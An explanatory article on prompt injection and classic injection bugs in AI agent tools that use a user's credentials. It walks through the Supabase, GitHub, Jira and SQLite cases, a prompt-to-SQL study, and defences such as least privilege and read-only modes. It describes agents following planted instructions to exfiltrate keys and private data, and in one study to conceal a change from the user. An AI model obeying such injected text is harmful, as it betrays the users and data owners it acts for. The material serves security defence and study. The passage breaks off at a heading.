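# Injection bugs in AI agent tools that act with a user's credentials

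## How a tool call borrows someone else's permissions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model requests. The model produces only text, so to query a database or send an email, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function (the tool) and supplies its arguments. Another program then runs the function. The de facto standard for these requests is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. By July 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the current version, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

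An MCP server is the program that offers tools and answers calls to them. It acts on another system, called its back end, such as a database, a web service or the operating system of its own machine. The server gets access with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to the back end what its holder may do. So a tool call can involve three different parties: the person who asked for the action, the author of the text that shaped the request and the owner of the credential.

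An outsider can exploit that gap in two ways, and can combine them. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction, and it lets the outsider direct a tool to do things its developers designed it to do. An ordinary programming bug in the tool can then let the same text reach data that the developers never meant to expose. These bugs are well known from web security. SQL injection lets input meant as a value change the database command around it. Command injection lets input add a shell command that the developer did not intend, and argument injection lets it add an unintended option to a command. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes a server send a network request to an address the attacker chooses.

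### One request, step by step

This example uses an invented online furniture shop with a standard software setup. An employee asks the shop's assistant why order 1182 is late. The assistant has one tool that reads records from the shop's database and another that sends email to customers.

The program the employee types into is the host. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture description, the host coordinates the model, handles consent and creates a separate client to connect to each server. The client fetches the server's list of tools, and the host puts that list in the model's input with the shop's standing instructions and the employee's question. The shop's developers, the employee and whoever wrote the server's tool descriptions have therefore each written part of this first prompt. So far, the only permission anyone has used is the employee's login to the assistant.

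Next the model writes the call, which names the record-reading tool and gives "orders" and "1182" as arguments. The employee chose neither the tool nor the arguments. For that reason, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs these requests, describes tools as "model-controlled". It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that clients show the user the inputs before sending them, but a host's developers can leave out both.

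The client now sends the message to the server. Microsoft's guide to hosted MCP servers distinguishes inbound authentication (who is calling the server) from outbound authentication (which identity the server uses to log in to the back end). On the inbound side, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional and tells local servers to take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings of the machine they run on. Every request must identify the client program, its capabilities and its protocol version, but none of these fields records which piece of text led the model to write the call.

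By design, MCP keeps the full conversation history with the host and passes each server only the context it needs. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it means the server can't use the conversation to tell whether the employee wanted a call or a stranger's text provoked it.

The server turns the arguments into a database command, logs in with its own account and runs the command. The database can check only that the request comes from the server's account. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes back ends that authorise on the server's identity alone, "without visibility into the originating agent or the intent" behind a call. The standard requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but the protocol cannot check that they do.

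When the rows come back, the host adds them to the model's input. One column holds the delivery note that the customer typed at checkout, so the prompt now includes text written by someone with no login to the assistant. If the customer worded that note as a request for another buyer's address, the model may write a second call to fetch it, and this call takes the same path and uses the same database account as the first. Security writers call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the text arrives through a document, a web page or a tool result.

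An attacker can also call a tool without going through the model. An MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them (PortSwigger, *MCP server vulnerabilities*), so anyone who can connect to an internet-facing server may be able to exploit a bug in it.

### Which credential sits behind the tool

How much harm a misled call can do depends mostly on the outbound credential, and these vary enormously.

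A server on the user's own machine normally runs under the user's operating-system account. Model Context Protocol's setup guide for the filesystem server warns that the server "can perform any file operations you can perform manually". The user gives the server a list of directories it may open, but the account it runs under can open far more. If the server's own path check fails, the operating system will not block access to the rest of the user's files.

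Other servers hold the user's OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorize a program to act in another service without sharing a password. The token's permissions can be narrow, but they are often broad. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), cites GitHub's server, where a user's blanket grant can cover reading and writing in both private and public code repositories.

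Microsoft's instructions for connecting an MCP server to its Foundry platform list an API key or a personal access token as one way to authenticate. If a whole team's agents share one key, the service receiving it treats them all as the same identity. A shared database role has the same problem, and the risk is greater because an administrator role can typically read and change every table, and a hurried developer is likely to have that login at hand. Cloud platforms also offer managed identities, which give the server short-lived tokens so that there is no password to store or leak, but the permissions still belong to the server.

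Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) follows one query through three of these arrangements to show which identity appears in the database's log. With a username and password, the log shows the login in the server's settings. With a managed identity, there is no password, and the log shows the application. With on-behalf-of authentication, the server exchanges the signed-in user's token for one that the database accepts and connects as that user. The log then shows the user, and the database can apply that user's permissions.

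That is an improvement, and in the furniture shop it would stop employees from using the assistant to reach tables they aren't allowed to read. But it doesn't solve the problem of the delivery note. When the customer's text triggers the call, the database correctly authenticates the employee, and the log records the query as the employee's even though the employee never asked for it.

Huang and colleagues examined 6,137 servers and found that close to half had authorization that was missing, cached or reused. Some servers do not check callers at all. Many authorize once, store the result and reuse it for every later call, whichever agent or script sends it. A smaller number tie authorization to the caller.

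### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The problem predates the web. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler stored in a system directory named SYSX, and they could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the language in a file named STAT in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were also there, in a file named BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the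 debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then looks for the faulty line of code and does not find one. Refusing file names in other directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to use them. Refusing SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and the directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing BILL would have left other sensitive files unprotected, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy concludes that the code was correct until the staff added the licence. The compiler then drew authority from both the customer who ran it and the licence, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. He called such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

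The accident was possible because the compiler had ambient authority, which is permission that applies to every request a program makes, whoever prompted the request. When the program names an object, the system checks the program's standing permissions. Anyone could type the name BILL, since the name itself carried no permission, and the compiler's licence gave access to the file. Similarly, when an MCP server has a database login, the tool's argument names what to access and the login provides the permission.

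Tymshare first tried a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and say on whose authority it was opening a file. This would have protected the billing file, BILL. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and programs needed authority over things other than files. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise its use. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. The compiler holds another for the statistics file and uses each for its own purpose. A customer with no right to write to BILL has no capability for it to hand over, so the attack cannot start. Unix programs pass around something similar, the file descriptor, which is a handle to a particular open file. A lecture from UT Austin uses it as an example.

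Hardy was not a neutral judge, since he worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on this principle. But later writers have backed him on the main point. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, rejects the claim that capabilities are formally equivalent to access lists, the more common arrangement in which the system looks up who may use which object.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) follows the access-list approach. When a server needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, it gives the model an identifier to send back later. The standard advises that for authenticated servers this identifier is "a name, not a capability". The server should check the caller's rights on every call, and MCP's security guidance forbids treating possession of the identifier as proof of identity. This matters because everything the model carries is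 text in its prompt, and an attacker can use misleading text to ask for a secret string as easily as for an address. However, each server's developers must write the check themselves and get it right.

The security company Quarkslab built a small modern version of Hardy's compiler to show what happens when a tool doesn't check whether the user is allowed to see the data it fetches. Its fictional medical assistant had a tool that fetched a patient's history by patient number, and the model supplied the number. A user logged in as patient 1 could get another patient's history by asking for it. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the model's standing instructions restricting it to the logged-in patient, and the direct request failed. But a hidden note on a web page, presented as a requirement of a medical study, still got the model to fetch patient 2's records. Quarkslab fixed this by changing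 the tool to compare the requested number with the user's login session (or, in a shorter version, to take the number from the session instead of from the model). The demonstration ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. A newer model might have ignored the hidden note, but the tool would still have lacked the check. The tool had no SQL injection bug, since it passed the patient number to the database separately from the command, as textbooks advise.

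### Why one kind of injection has a cure

That textbook advice deserves a closer look, because it is what prompt injection lacks. Suppose the furniture shop's tool looks up customers by surname, and its code builds the command by joining strings:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '` + input + `'`

This works for Baker but fails for O'Brien, because the database's parser takes the apostrophe as the end of the value and tries to read "Brien" as part of the command, which causes an error. If an attacker put valid SQL after the apostrophe, the database would run it and return the result. Both problems occur because the parser receives the command and the value as one string and has to separate them using punctuation that the input can also contain.

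The fix is to send the command and the value separately. In a parameterised query, the code sends `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?` as the command and the surname as a value for the `?`. The parser determines the command's structure from the command alone, so the database only compares the value with surnames, whatever characters it contains, including apostrophes.

A language model has no such slot. It receives the shop's instructions, the employee's question and the customer's delivery note as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and predicts what comes next. Developers can put labels around the note, which become more text in the same sequence, or train the model to give more weight to some parts of the sequence than to others. These measures can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the note, but they don't guarantee that it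 won't.

People in the field disagree about how closely to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security, map prompt injection to a category of "Instruction Injection and Confused-Deputy Attacks" that also includes the standard catalogue entries for SQL and command injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous because developers who know SQL injection expect a fix like parameterised queries, and he thinks there may never be one. He would rather they treat the model as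 an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what it can do.

The three accounts agree on the cause, but David C has the better argument about the remedy, and his phrase also describes where Hardy's solution stops working. Capabilities solved the compiler's problem because ordinary code can keep the customer's reference in one variable and the statistics file's reference in another. A model given two references still chooses between them by reading a prompt that mixes everyone's text.

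Prompt injection and SQL injection can work in sequence in an agent's tool: prompt injection determines the argument, and a SQL injection bug determines how much that argument can do. Parameterised queries remove the bug, but the model can still be misled, as in Quarkslab's patient example. Parameterisation also protects only the values in a query, so it can't protect a tool like `execute_sql`, one of the MCP standard's own examples, whose argument is an entire SQL query. Such a tool has to rely on checks of the query and on the permissions of the database account.

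### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker who misleads the model can steal data through an agent only if three conditions hold, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can write, and it can send data outside (exfiltration). The furniture shop's assistant meets these conditions through the customer database, the delivery note and the email tool, respectively. Willison points out that a web request, an image loaded from a remote address or a link the user clicks can also carry stolen data, so removing the email tool might not be enough.

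He particularly objects that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. The developers of a database server and an email server may each have thought hard about their own tool, but the dangerous combination arises when a user installs both. Vendors who control a whole product have usually responded to reports by blocking the route by which data could leave. Users who assemble their own tools have no vendor to do that. He is also unimpressed by products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which in web security "is very much a failing grade", because an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through.

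The trifecta tests for data theft but misses sabotage. In the Tymshare case, the compiler destroyed the billing records, and the customer didn't need a way to get data out. An agent that reads strangers' text and can write to a database is a hazard even if it can't send data out. The test also depends on knowing what each tool can really do, and a bug can give a tool access its owner doesn't know about. SQL injection may let a tool reach private tables when its owner believes it is confined to public ones, and SSRF may let a tool send data out when it appears to have no way to do so.

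### Forty tables, three tables, one table

The furniture shop's MCP server uses a database account that can read 40 tables, because somebody reused the account that produces the company's reports. The developers meant the tool to expose three of them: orders, deliveries and customer contacts. The customer who typed the delivery note is allowed to see only the orders table, and only the rows for his own purchases.

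The account can read a set of tables *A*, and the tool should expose a set *T*. If the tool is sound, a misled agent can reach only the tables in both sets, *A* ∩ *T*. An injection bug in the tool lets the agent bypass the tool's limits and reach all of *A*.

| Situation | Tables within reach |
|---|---|
| The customer's own rights | 1 (his own rows) |
| Misled agent, no bug in the tool | 3 |
| Misled agent, injection bug in the tool | 40 |
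| Misled agent, same bug, account limited to the 3 tables | 3 |

The bug gives the attacker access to 37 additional tables, and limiting the account's permissions would prevent this. This is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. It is useful in practice because it works before anyone has found the bug. Fixing the query would also limit the attacker to three tables, but someone would have to notice the flaw first, and the fix wouldn't protect against other flaws.

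Counting database tables is a crude measure, because one table of password-reset codes may matter more than thirty of old stock levels. David C notes that SQL injection can also let an attacker alter a database or even run code as the database server. The last line of the table can therefore be trusted only if the account limited to three tables is also read-only and cannot use the special functions that reach files or the operating system.

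Even then, the delivery note could make the assistant read two tables that the note's author has no right to see, along with every other customer's orders. Quarkslab's repair would not help, because the logged-in user here is the employee, who may read all three tables. David C relays a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If the shop applied this rule to rows as well as tables, the note could reach only the customer's own orders. However, once the assistant had read the note, it could no longer look up why order 1182 is late, because the reason is in the deliveries table.

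## Supabase and GitHub: data leaks without a bug in the tool

As long as the furniture shop's tool had no bug, it limited a misled agent to three tables out of forty. Many tools have no such limit because they are meant to let the agent do whatever its user can do, so an attacker who misleads the agent doesn't need a bug. Researchers demonstrated this in mid-2025 on the database platform Supabase and the code-hosting site GitHub. Neither vendor had a bug to fix, so both have since added settings, warnings and filters. The two demonstrations are a fair test of each remedy.

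### The ticket and the token table

Supabase hosts Postgres databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets a developer's AI assistant work on them. One of the server's tools, `execute_sql`, runs any query the model writes, so only the account's permissions limit what the agent can do.

Every request to a Postgres database runs under a role, a named account with its own permissions. Postgres first checks whether the role has a grant for the table. If the table has row-level security (RLS), Postgres then applies rules called policies, which limit the rows the role may see, for example to the tickets of the customer who is asking. Supabase's *API keys* lists three roles for requests from apps: `anon` for visitors who have not signed in, `authenticated` for signed-in users, and `service_role` for programs holding a secret key. Postgres always skips the policies for `service_role` because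 that role has an attribute named BYPASSRLS.

General Analysis, an AI security company, set up a mock support desk on Supabase with row-level security switched on. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a blog post from a company that sells access control for agents, lays out who could do what:

| Who | Role | Support tickets | `integration_tokens` table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | Own tickets only | No access |
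| Support worker | A limited support role | Read and reply | No access |
| Developer's agent | `service_role` | Everything | Everything |

The `integration_tokens` table held keys to other online services. The attacker, posing as a customer, filed a ticket through the public form. The ticket included instructions for the developer's coding assistant to read the token table and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, points out that these instructions did no harm at the support desk because the staff there had no access to the table.

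The leak began when a developer asked for the latest tickets in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent looked up the database's structure and fetched the newest ticket, which put the attacker's message into the model's prompt. The model then wrote one query that selected every row of `integration_tokens` and another that inserted the results into the table of support messages. The attacker reloaded the ticket page and read the keys. Row-level security worked correctly at that step, because its policy lets customers read the messages in their own tickets.

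In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison notes that most attacks of this kind need a user to combine several MCP servers. But Supabase's server alone supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta (access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out).

### Did the agent bypass row-level security?

General Analysis wrote that the agent's role "bypasses all row-level security (RLS) protections". Supabase rejected this in its September 2025 reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*. The company wrote that MCP does not bypass protections such as RLS, which "remain fully enforced", and that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP.

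Running the same query on the token table under different roles can test the two statements. The query returns nothing or a permission error under `anon`, and every key under `service_role`. Supabase is right in the sense that Postgres follows its configuration both times, and the MCP server doesn't disable or bypass it. But if the policies had limited the agent's query, it would have returned nothing. Supabase concedes this in the next sentence of its reply, which says that the server "may operate at a higher privilege (as was this case)". A developer who reads "fully enforced" as a promise that policies will protect customers' data from the agent would be badly misled, so General Analysis and Willison are right on that practical point.

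Both statements would be true if the agent connected under a role that policies apply to. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, proposed this in July 2025, saying it would limit an attack to rows the user is already allowed to see. Another replied that an attacker could still collect data from each user in turn. The table above suggests that an agent with the support worker's role could not have read the keys, but could have copied other customers' tickets into the attacker's ticket.

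Supabase's point about leaks corrects an exaggeration. Pomerium calls the case a "data leak", and Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks*, a tutorial based on it, states that the attack "compromised a customer support system", but the support desk was a mock-up and no customer lost anything. Still, the lack of reports is fairly weak evidence that nobody has used the technique. The queries run under a legitimate credential, so in a log they look like the developer's own work. *Systematization of Knowledge* argues that a support task reading `integration_tokens` would stand out, which is true if someone is watching for it. However, this version of the attack leaves the stolen keys in a ticket that support staff can open, so if it were common, some of them would probably have noticed.

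A Supabase engineer wrote on Hacker News that General Analysis had not followed the company's procedure for reporting flaws or answered its messages. He also said that Supabase had added protections a few weeks earlier and that the published attacks no longer worked against them.

### A public issue and a private salary

GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) on most public repositories. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and anyone can read the pull requests on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and create pull requests with the user's credential.

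Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner published on May 26, 2025, describes an attack on a demonstration account that had a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects. The researchers opened an issue on the Pacman repository. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they praised the project in the issue and regretted that its author was not better known. They asked for a section about the author, based on the descriptions in all the author's repositories, and for a list of those repositories, and added that the author did not care about privacy.

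The researchers then acted as the owner and asked Claude Desktop, running the Claude 4 Opus model, to look at the open issues. The agent found the issue, read the private repositories and wrote information from them into a pull request on the Pacman repository. The pull request named a private project, "Jupiter Star", and revealed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

Each call was within the permissions of the owner's credential, which covered both the public and private repositories. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* says, "Everything here is working as designed". Invariant Labs calls this a "critical vulnerability" but also states that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub cannot solve the problem with a patch.

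A narrower credential would have stopped the leak, and GitHub already offered one. GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) announced in March, two months before the demonstration, that personal access tokens with selectable repositories and permissions had left public preview after two years. With a token limited to the Pacman repository, the agent could have followed every instruction in the issue and found nothing private to publish. Invariant Labs also recommends least privilege, but says that token permissions "often impose rigid constraints". A developer who switches between public and private projects all day will want one token for both.

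Invariant Labs proposes instead to allow only one repository per session, and sells a product that implements this. Software between the agent and the server compares the repository named in each call with those named earlier, and blocks the call if they differ. In the demonstration, this would have let the agent read the Pacman issue but stopped it from opening the first private repository. The example rule compares only calls that name a repository, so it would need a separate clause for a tool that lists all of a user's repositories. Without that clause, the names of private projects could still leak, and Willison considers the request for those names the key part of the attack.

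### Closing the way out

Supabase's read-only mode runs the agent's queries as a Postgres user that cannot change data. It also disables tools that alter a project, such as those that deploy code, according to the server's setup guide. In the support-desk demonstration, this mode would have let the agent read the keys but not insert them into the ticket. Willison credits Supabase with recommending the setting before the controversy. GitHub's server also has a read-only mode, which would have prevented the pull request.

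But the keys would still have entered the model's prompt, and an agent usually has other tools. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack by the security company Zenity Labs, also against Cursor. A support email became a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking system that the agent could read. The ticket was disguised as an error report, with instructions for the agent to find a particular kind of string in the code and check it on a website. The string was a secret, and the request to the website would send it to the attacker. Read-only database access doesn't prevent web requests, so a user who relies on it has to check every other tool the agent has.

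Since August 2025, GitHub has scanned outgoing data in the remote version of its server, which it runs itself. The scan covers tool calls that involve public repositories and blocks those containing an exposed secret, such as a password or key. GitHub lets most users override a block, and acknowledges that scanning will not stop "non-secret data leaks". Invariant Labs' demonstration leaked that kind of data. A scanner can recognise an access key because keys tend to have a fixed format, which a salary lacks. The scan would have suited the Supabase case much better, because the attacker wanted keys.

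### Keeping private data out of reach

Limiting what the agent can read is more reliable if the limit separates the private data from the attacker's text. On GitHub, the issue was in one repository and the salary in another, so a token or rule that limits access by repository can keep them apart. Supabase lets users restrict the server to one project, which protects their other projects. But in the support-desk demonstration, the tickets and the keys were in two tables in the same project, so this restriction would not have protected the keys.

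Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live data of real customers. It suggests using a development database instead, or a copy with the sensitive values replaced. This would have prevented the leak, because a development database contains no real keys and customers don't see what the agent writes there. But the agent also couldn't have done what the developer asked, because the latest real tickets aren't there either. The advice suits a tool for building apps, which is how Supabase describes its server, but it doesn't suit a tool for running a support desk.

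Supabase's own reply says that "vibe coders", who build apps mostly by instructing an AI, develop on the live database instead of creating a separate one, so they tend not to adopt the company's safest remedy. Often one person builds and launches the whole app, with no security team to object.

### Keeping the attacker's text out

A server can also try to stop the model from obeying hostile text. Supabase's server wraps query results in a warning not to follow any commands inside them. The engineer on Hacker News reported that this made attacks much less likely to succeed, even against weaker models such as Claude Haiku 3.5. Supabase tested on weak models because it considers them more susceptible, so a warning that works for them should also work for stronger ones. The GitHub demonstration gives some reason to doubt this, because Claude 4 Opus, among the strongest models of its day, followed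 what Invariant Labs calls a fairly simplistic injection. Newer models may well ignore both of these attacks, but that would be weak evidence that they would ignore attacks worded differently.

Other programmers in the same discussion were scathing. One, posting as tptacek, compared the warning to cleaning up a stranger's code before running it with full trust, which he said had never worked. He proposed having one model context read the tickets and another write the database queries, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. By September, Supabase had moved closer to this view. It wrote that its warnings and experiments with classifiers "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and it recommended CaMeL, a design built on a similar separation, to companies that run the whole system themselves. Supabase still describes the wrapping as "not foolproof" in its current documentation.

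GitHub added two filters in December 2025. One, on by default, removes text that a person viewing the page wouldn't see, such as invisible characters and hidden parts of code blocks. Attackers can use such text to hide instructions from users. The filter would not have changed the Pacman issue, which was written in visible English.

The other filter, Lockdown mode, screens text by its author. When it is on, the agent can see content from a public repository only if the author has push access, which is the right to change the code there (GitHub, 2025). An agent that tried to open the Pacman issue would get an error. When a user proposed this idea in the spring, DevClass called it "interesting but crude" because it would also hide many useful contributions. That description is fair, since public issues exist so that strangers can report problems, and an owner who asks for a summary of them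 under Lockdown mode will get only the ones written by people with push access. The loss is small for an agent that works on the project's own code, but an agent that sorts incoming bug reports would be unable to see most of them. Lockdown mode is off by default.

### Asking the user each time

Both vendors' defences also depend on the user. Claude Desktop and Cursor normally ask the user to confirm each tool call before it runs, and Supabase advises users to keep this setting on and read the details. Confirmation could well have prevented the leak in the support-desk demonstration. A developer who had asked for the latest ticket would have seen a request to read `integration_tokens`, and then another to insert the results into a customer's ticket. An attentive developer should notice that something is wrong with either request.

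The GitHub leak would have been harder to catch. The issue contained a request for a section about the author, and reading the descriptions of the author's other projects is a natural way to write one. The calls would have looked like normal work on the issue, which the owner had asked the agent to do. The confirmation window shows the proposed action but can't show whose text prompted it. To catch the leak, the owner would have had to know which repositories were private and read the proposed change to the end.

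People also stop reading what they approve. Invariant Labs reports that many users already choose "Always Allow" and no longer watch individual actions, though it gives no figures. Supabase warns its users about approval fatigue, saying "it will happen". It also warns of what it calls a visibility attack, in which part of a call is off screen, so even a careful user approves something they haven't seen. A Hacker News commenter considered the problem unavoidable, because having to authorise every operation "would defeat the entire point of the system".

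Both demonstrations needed a write to get the data out, into the ticket in one case and into the pull request in the other. A user who let reads run automatically but checked every write would have far fewer approval prompts to read, and the private data would appear in the text awaiting approval. This works only if the user treats anything that sends data as a write. Zenity Labs' attack needed only a visit to a website, which most people would think of as reading.

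### What the two servers allow now

Most of the later changes concern the credential. When Supabase wrote its September 2025 reply, users ran its server themselves or through another company. Supabase (2025) launched a hosted version that October. Its browser login replaced tokens that users had to create and paste in, but users had to grant the agent either every permission or none. Read-only mode and project scoping remained optional settings in the server's web address. Supabase's setup pages add these settings, but if a user types the address without them, the agent is not limited to reading and can reach every project in the organisation.

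Supabase (2026) took another year, until August 2026, to begin offering tokens limited to particular projects and permissions. At first these tokens did not work with the MCP server, so anyone who connected it with a token had to use one with full access to the account. According to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, the tokens users create in its dashboard are now limited by default, and each MCP tool works only if the token includes the matching permission. Users can still create a full-access token, which also covers any project they join later.

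Also in August 2026, Supabase (2026) introduced another option for large customers, a company-wide login that runs every query an employee makes through Claude with that employee's own Supabase permissions. This would not have changed the result of the support-desk demonstration if the developer was allowed to read the token table, as developers often are.

GitHub has made similar improvements to its credentials. In September 2025, it added a login that issues short-lived credentials, which are less useful to a thief than a permanent token (GitHub, 2025). This does not help against a misled agent, which already has a valid credential to use. Since January 2026, the server has also hidden tools that the user's token does not permit (GitHub, 2026). The token's permissions already limited what the agent could do, so the main benefit is a shorter list of tools for the model to process.

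A careful GitHub user can now prevent Invariant Labs' attack in several ways, and could have prevented it with a narrow token when the researchers published it. Supabase's users have less control because the new permissions apply to the whole database. A token can allow or forbid `execute_sql`, but it cannot allow access to the tickets table while forbidding access to the token table. Postgres can restrict access by table, since a role without a grant for a table gets a permission error. This applies even to `service_role`, which is exempt from policies. But an app's own code may use `service_role` to fetch the keys it needs, so removing the grant could break the app. The agent would need a separate role, and Supabase's server has no option for choosing one.

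## Anthropic's SQLite server: SQL injection that plants instructions for the agent

In the Supabase demonstration, the attacker submitted a ticket through the ordinary form, and nothing checked it before the agent read it. A more careful support desk would screen new tickets first. In June 2025, the security company Trend Micro described how an attacker could use conventional SQL injection to get a ticket past that screening and into an agent's prompt. The vulnerability was in Anthropic's example MCP server for SQLite, a database engine that keeps a whole database in one file.

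Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an attack on an imagined support desk. Customers file tickets through a web form, and a support engineer or bot uses an agent to work through every ticket marked "open". Tickets awaiting a safety check are marked "pending". The attacker submits a ticket containing SQL that makes the database store two tickets instead of one. The first is a decoy, and the second is already marked "open" and contains instructions for the model. When the agent reaches the second ticket, the model follows the instructions and uses a separate email tool to send a file of customer data to the attacker.

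### One INSERT, two tickets

Suppose the furniture shop stores complaints in a table with two columns, one for the customer's text and one for the ticket's status. Here are an unsafe and a safe way to write the Python code:

```python
# Unsafe: the customer's text becomes part of the command
db.execute(f"INSERT INTO tickets (body, status) VALUES ('{body}', 'pending')")

# Safe: the customer's text travels separately, as a value
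db.execute("INSERT INTO tickets (body, status) VALUES (?, 'pending')", (body,))
```

Both lines do the same thing with "The drawer sticks". The difference matters because a single INSERT command can add several rows, with commas between them:

```sql
INSERT INTO tickets (body, status)
VALUES ('The drawer sticks', 'pending'),
       ('The handle is loose', 'open')
```

This is ordinary SQL when a developer writes it. But the unsafe line lets a customer build a command with the same structure by typing punctuation that ends the first row early and starts a second. The customer then chooses the second row's status as well as its text. With the safe line, the database stores that punctuation as text in the body of one pending ticket.

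Another easy defence would be to leave `status` out of the developer's code and have the database fill in "pending" by default. The code names the columns before the customer's text begins, so extra rows can fill only those columns, and the second ticket would be pending too. This would block this particular attack, though the line of code would still be unsafe.

### What the attacker gains by skipping "pending"

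Trend Micro compares the planted ticket to stored cross-site scripting (XSS). In XSS, a website includes an attacker's text in a page without encoding it, and another user's browser runs the text as a script with that user's login. In stored XSS, the application saves the text, for example in a ticket or comment, and later shows it to someone else (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026, *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*). Similarly, the planted ticket does nothing until an agent with the support engineer's tools reads it.

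The comparison with XSS describes the attack's route well, but the fix for XSS doesn't carry over. A website can encode the attacker's text so that the browser displays it instead of running it. Models have no equivalent encoding, which gives attackers a reason to get around any check that screens pending tickets for prompt injection. Trend Micro points out that the planted ticket bypasses such a check because it was never pending.

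The SQL injection mainly helps an attacker when a filter screens new tickets, because it lets every hostile ticket get past the filter. A support desk that sends new tickets straight to its agent is open to attack without any bug, as in the Supabase demonstration. The attacker may also be able to use the injection to fill in other columns, such as the sender's name, and make the ticket look like a note from a colleague.

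When the agent reads tickets, it wrongly treats "open" as proof that a check took place, though it is only a word in a column. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose making the database enforce such rules. In one of their policies, every row has a `sanitized` column, which starts as false and becomes true only after a check. The database then removes from query results any row that depends on unchecked data. This would keep the planted ticket away from the agent as long as the attacker could not set `sanitized` to true, so the code that stores tickets should not mention that column either. The policy is also only as reliable as the check, because if a filter misses a cleverly worded instruction, the database will pass it on as clean.

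### When the model writes the malicious query

Trend Micro's attack starts with SQL injection and ends with prompt injection. Earlier research studied the reverse, in which an attacker's text leads the model to write harmful SQL. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) named this prompt-to-SQL injection in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a job-advertising site with a chatbot that used LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software. LangChain had the model turn each question into a query, ran the query and gave the model the results to write up. The chatbot's database login could read and change every table.

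The researchers ran seven attacks on GPT-3.5, 30 times each. With LangChain's standard prompt, a plain English request was enough to list every user or change someone's phone number. They then added rules to the prompt. A rule against changing data failed when the attacker included a fake record showing that the model had already obeyed the same request. A rule limiting each user to their own data failed when the attacker claimed to be the other user.

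Two of the attacks were indirect, with the hostile text stored in a job advert. In one, the attacker instructed the chatbot to answer that there were no vacancies. This worked every time on a version that ran one query per question, and 60% of the time on an agent version that could run several. The other attack is the closest to Trend Micro's ticket. The attacker instructed the agent to change another user's email address, which would let the attacker take over that account, and then to answer the original question without mentioning the advert. The agent did both when an innocent user asked about the jobs on offer. The attacker submitted the advert to the database through the site's normal form, without SQL injection.

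When the researchers repeated the attacks on other models, GPT-4 did not make the email change. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did, but left signs of it in their answers. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would obey the same wording. The choice of login is the more lasting problem, because a job-search chatbot doesn't need permission to delete the users table. Pedro and colleagues propose four defences, two of which address this without relying on the model's judgement. One restricts the login's permissions, and the other rewrites each query to cover only the rows its user may see. The other two defences are a second model that checks for attacks and a prompt that already contains the user's data, so that the chatbot has less reason to query for it.

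*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, added another library, LlamaIndex, and found the problem in five real applications. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian have since extended the idea to eight kinds of web attack, including XSS and SSRF. They conclude that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to the vulnerability rather than creating it. It therefore matters which component contains the bug, and in the SQLite case this is less clear than Trend Micro's account suggests.

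### Would the quick patch work?
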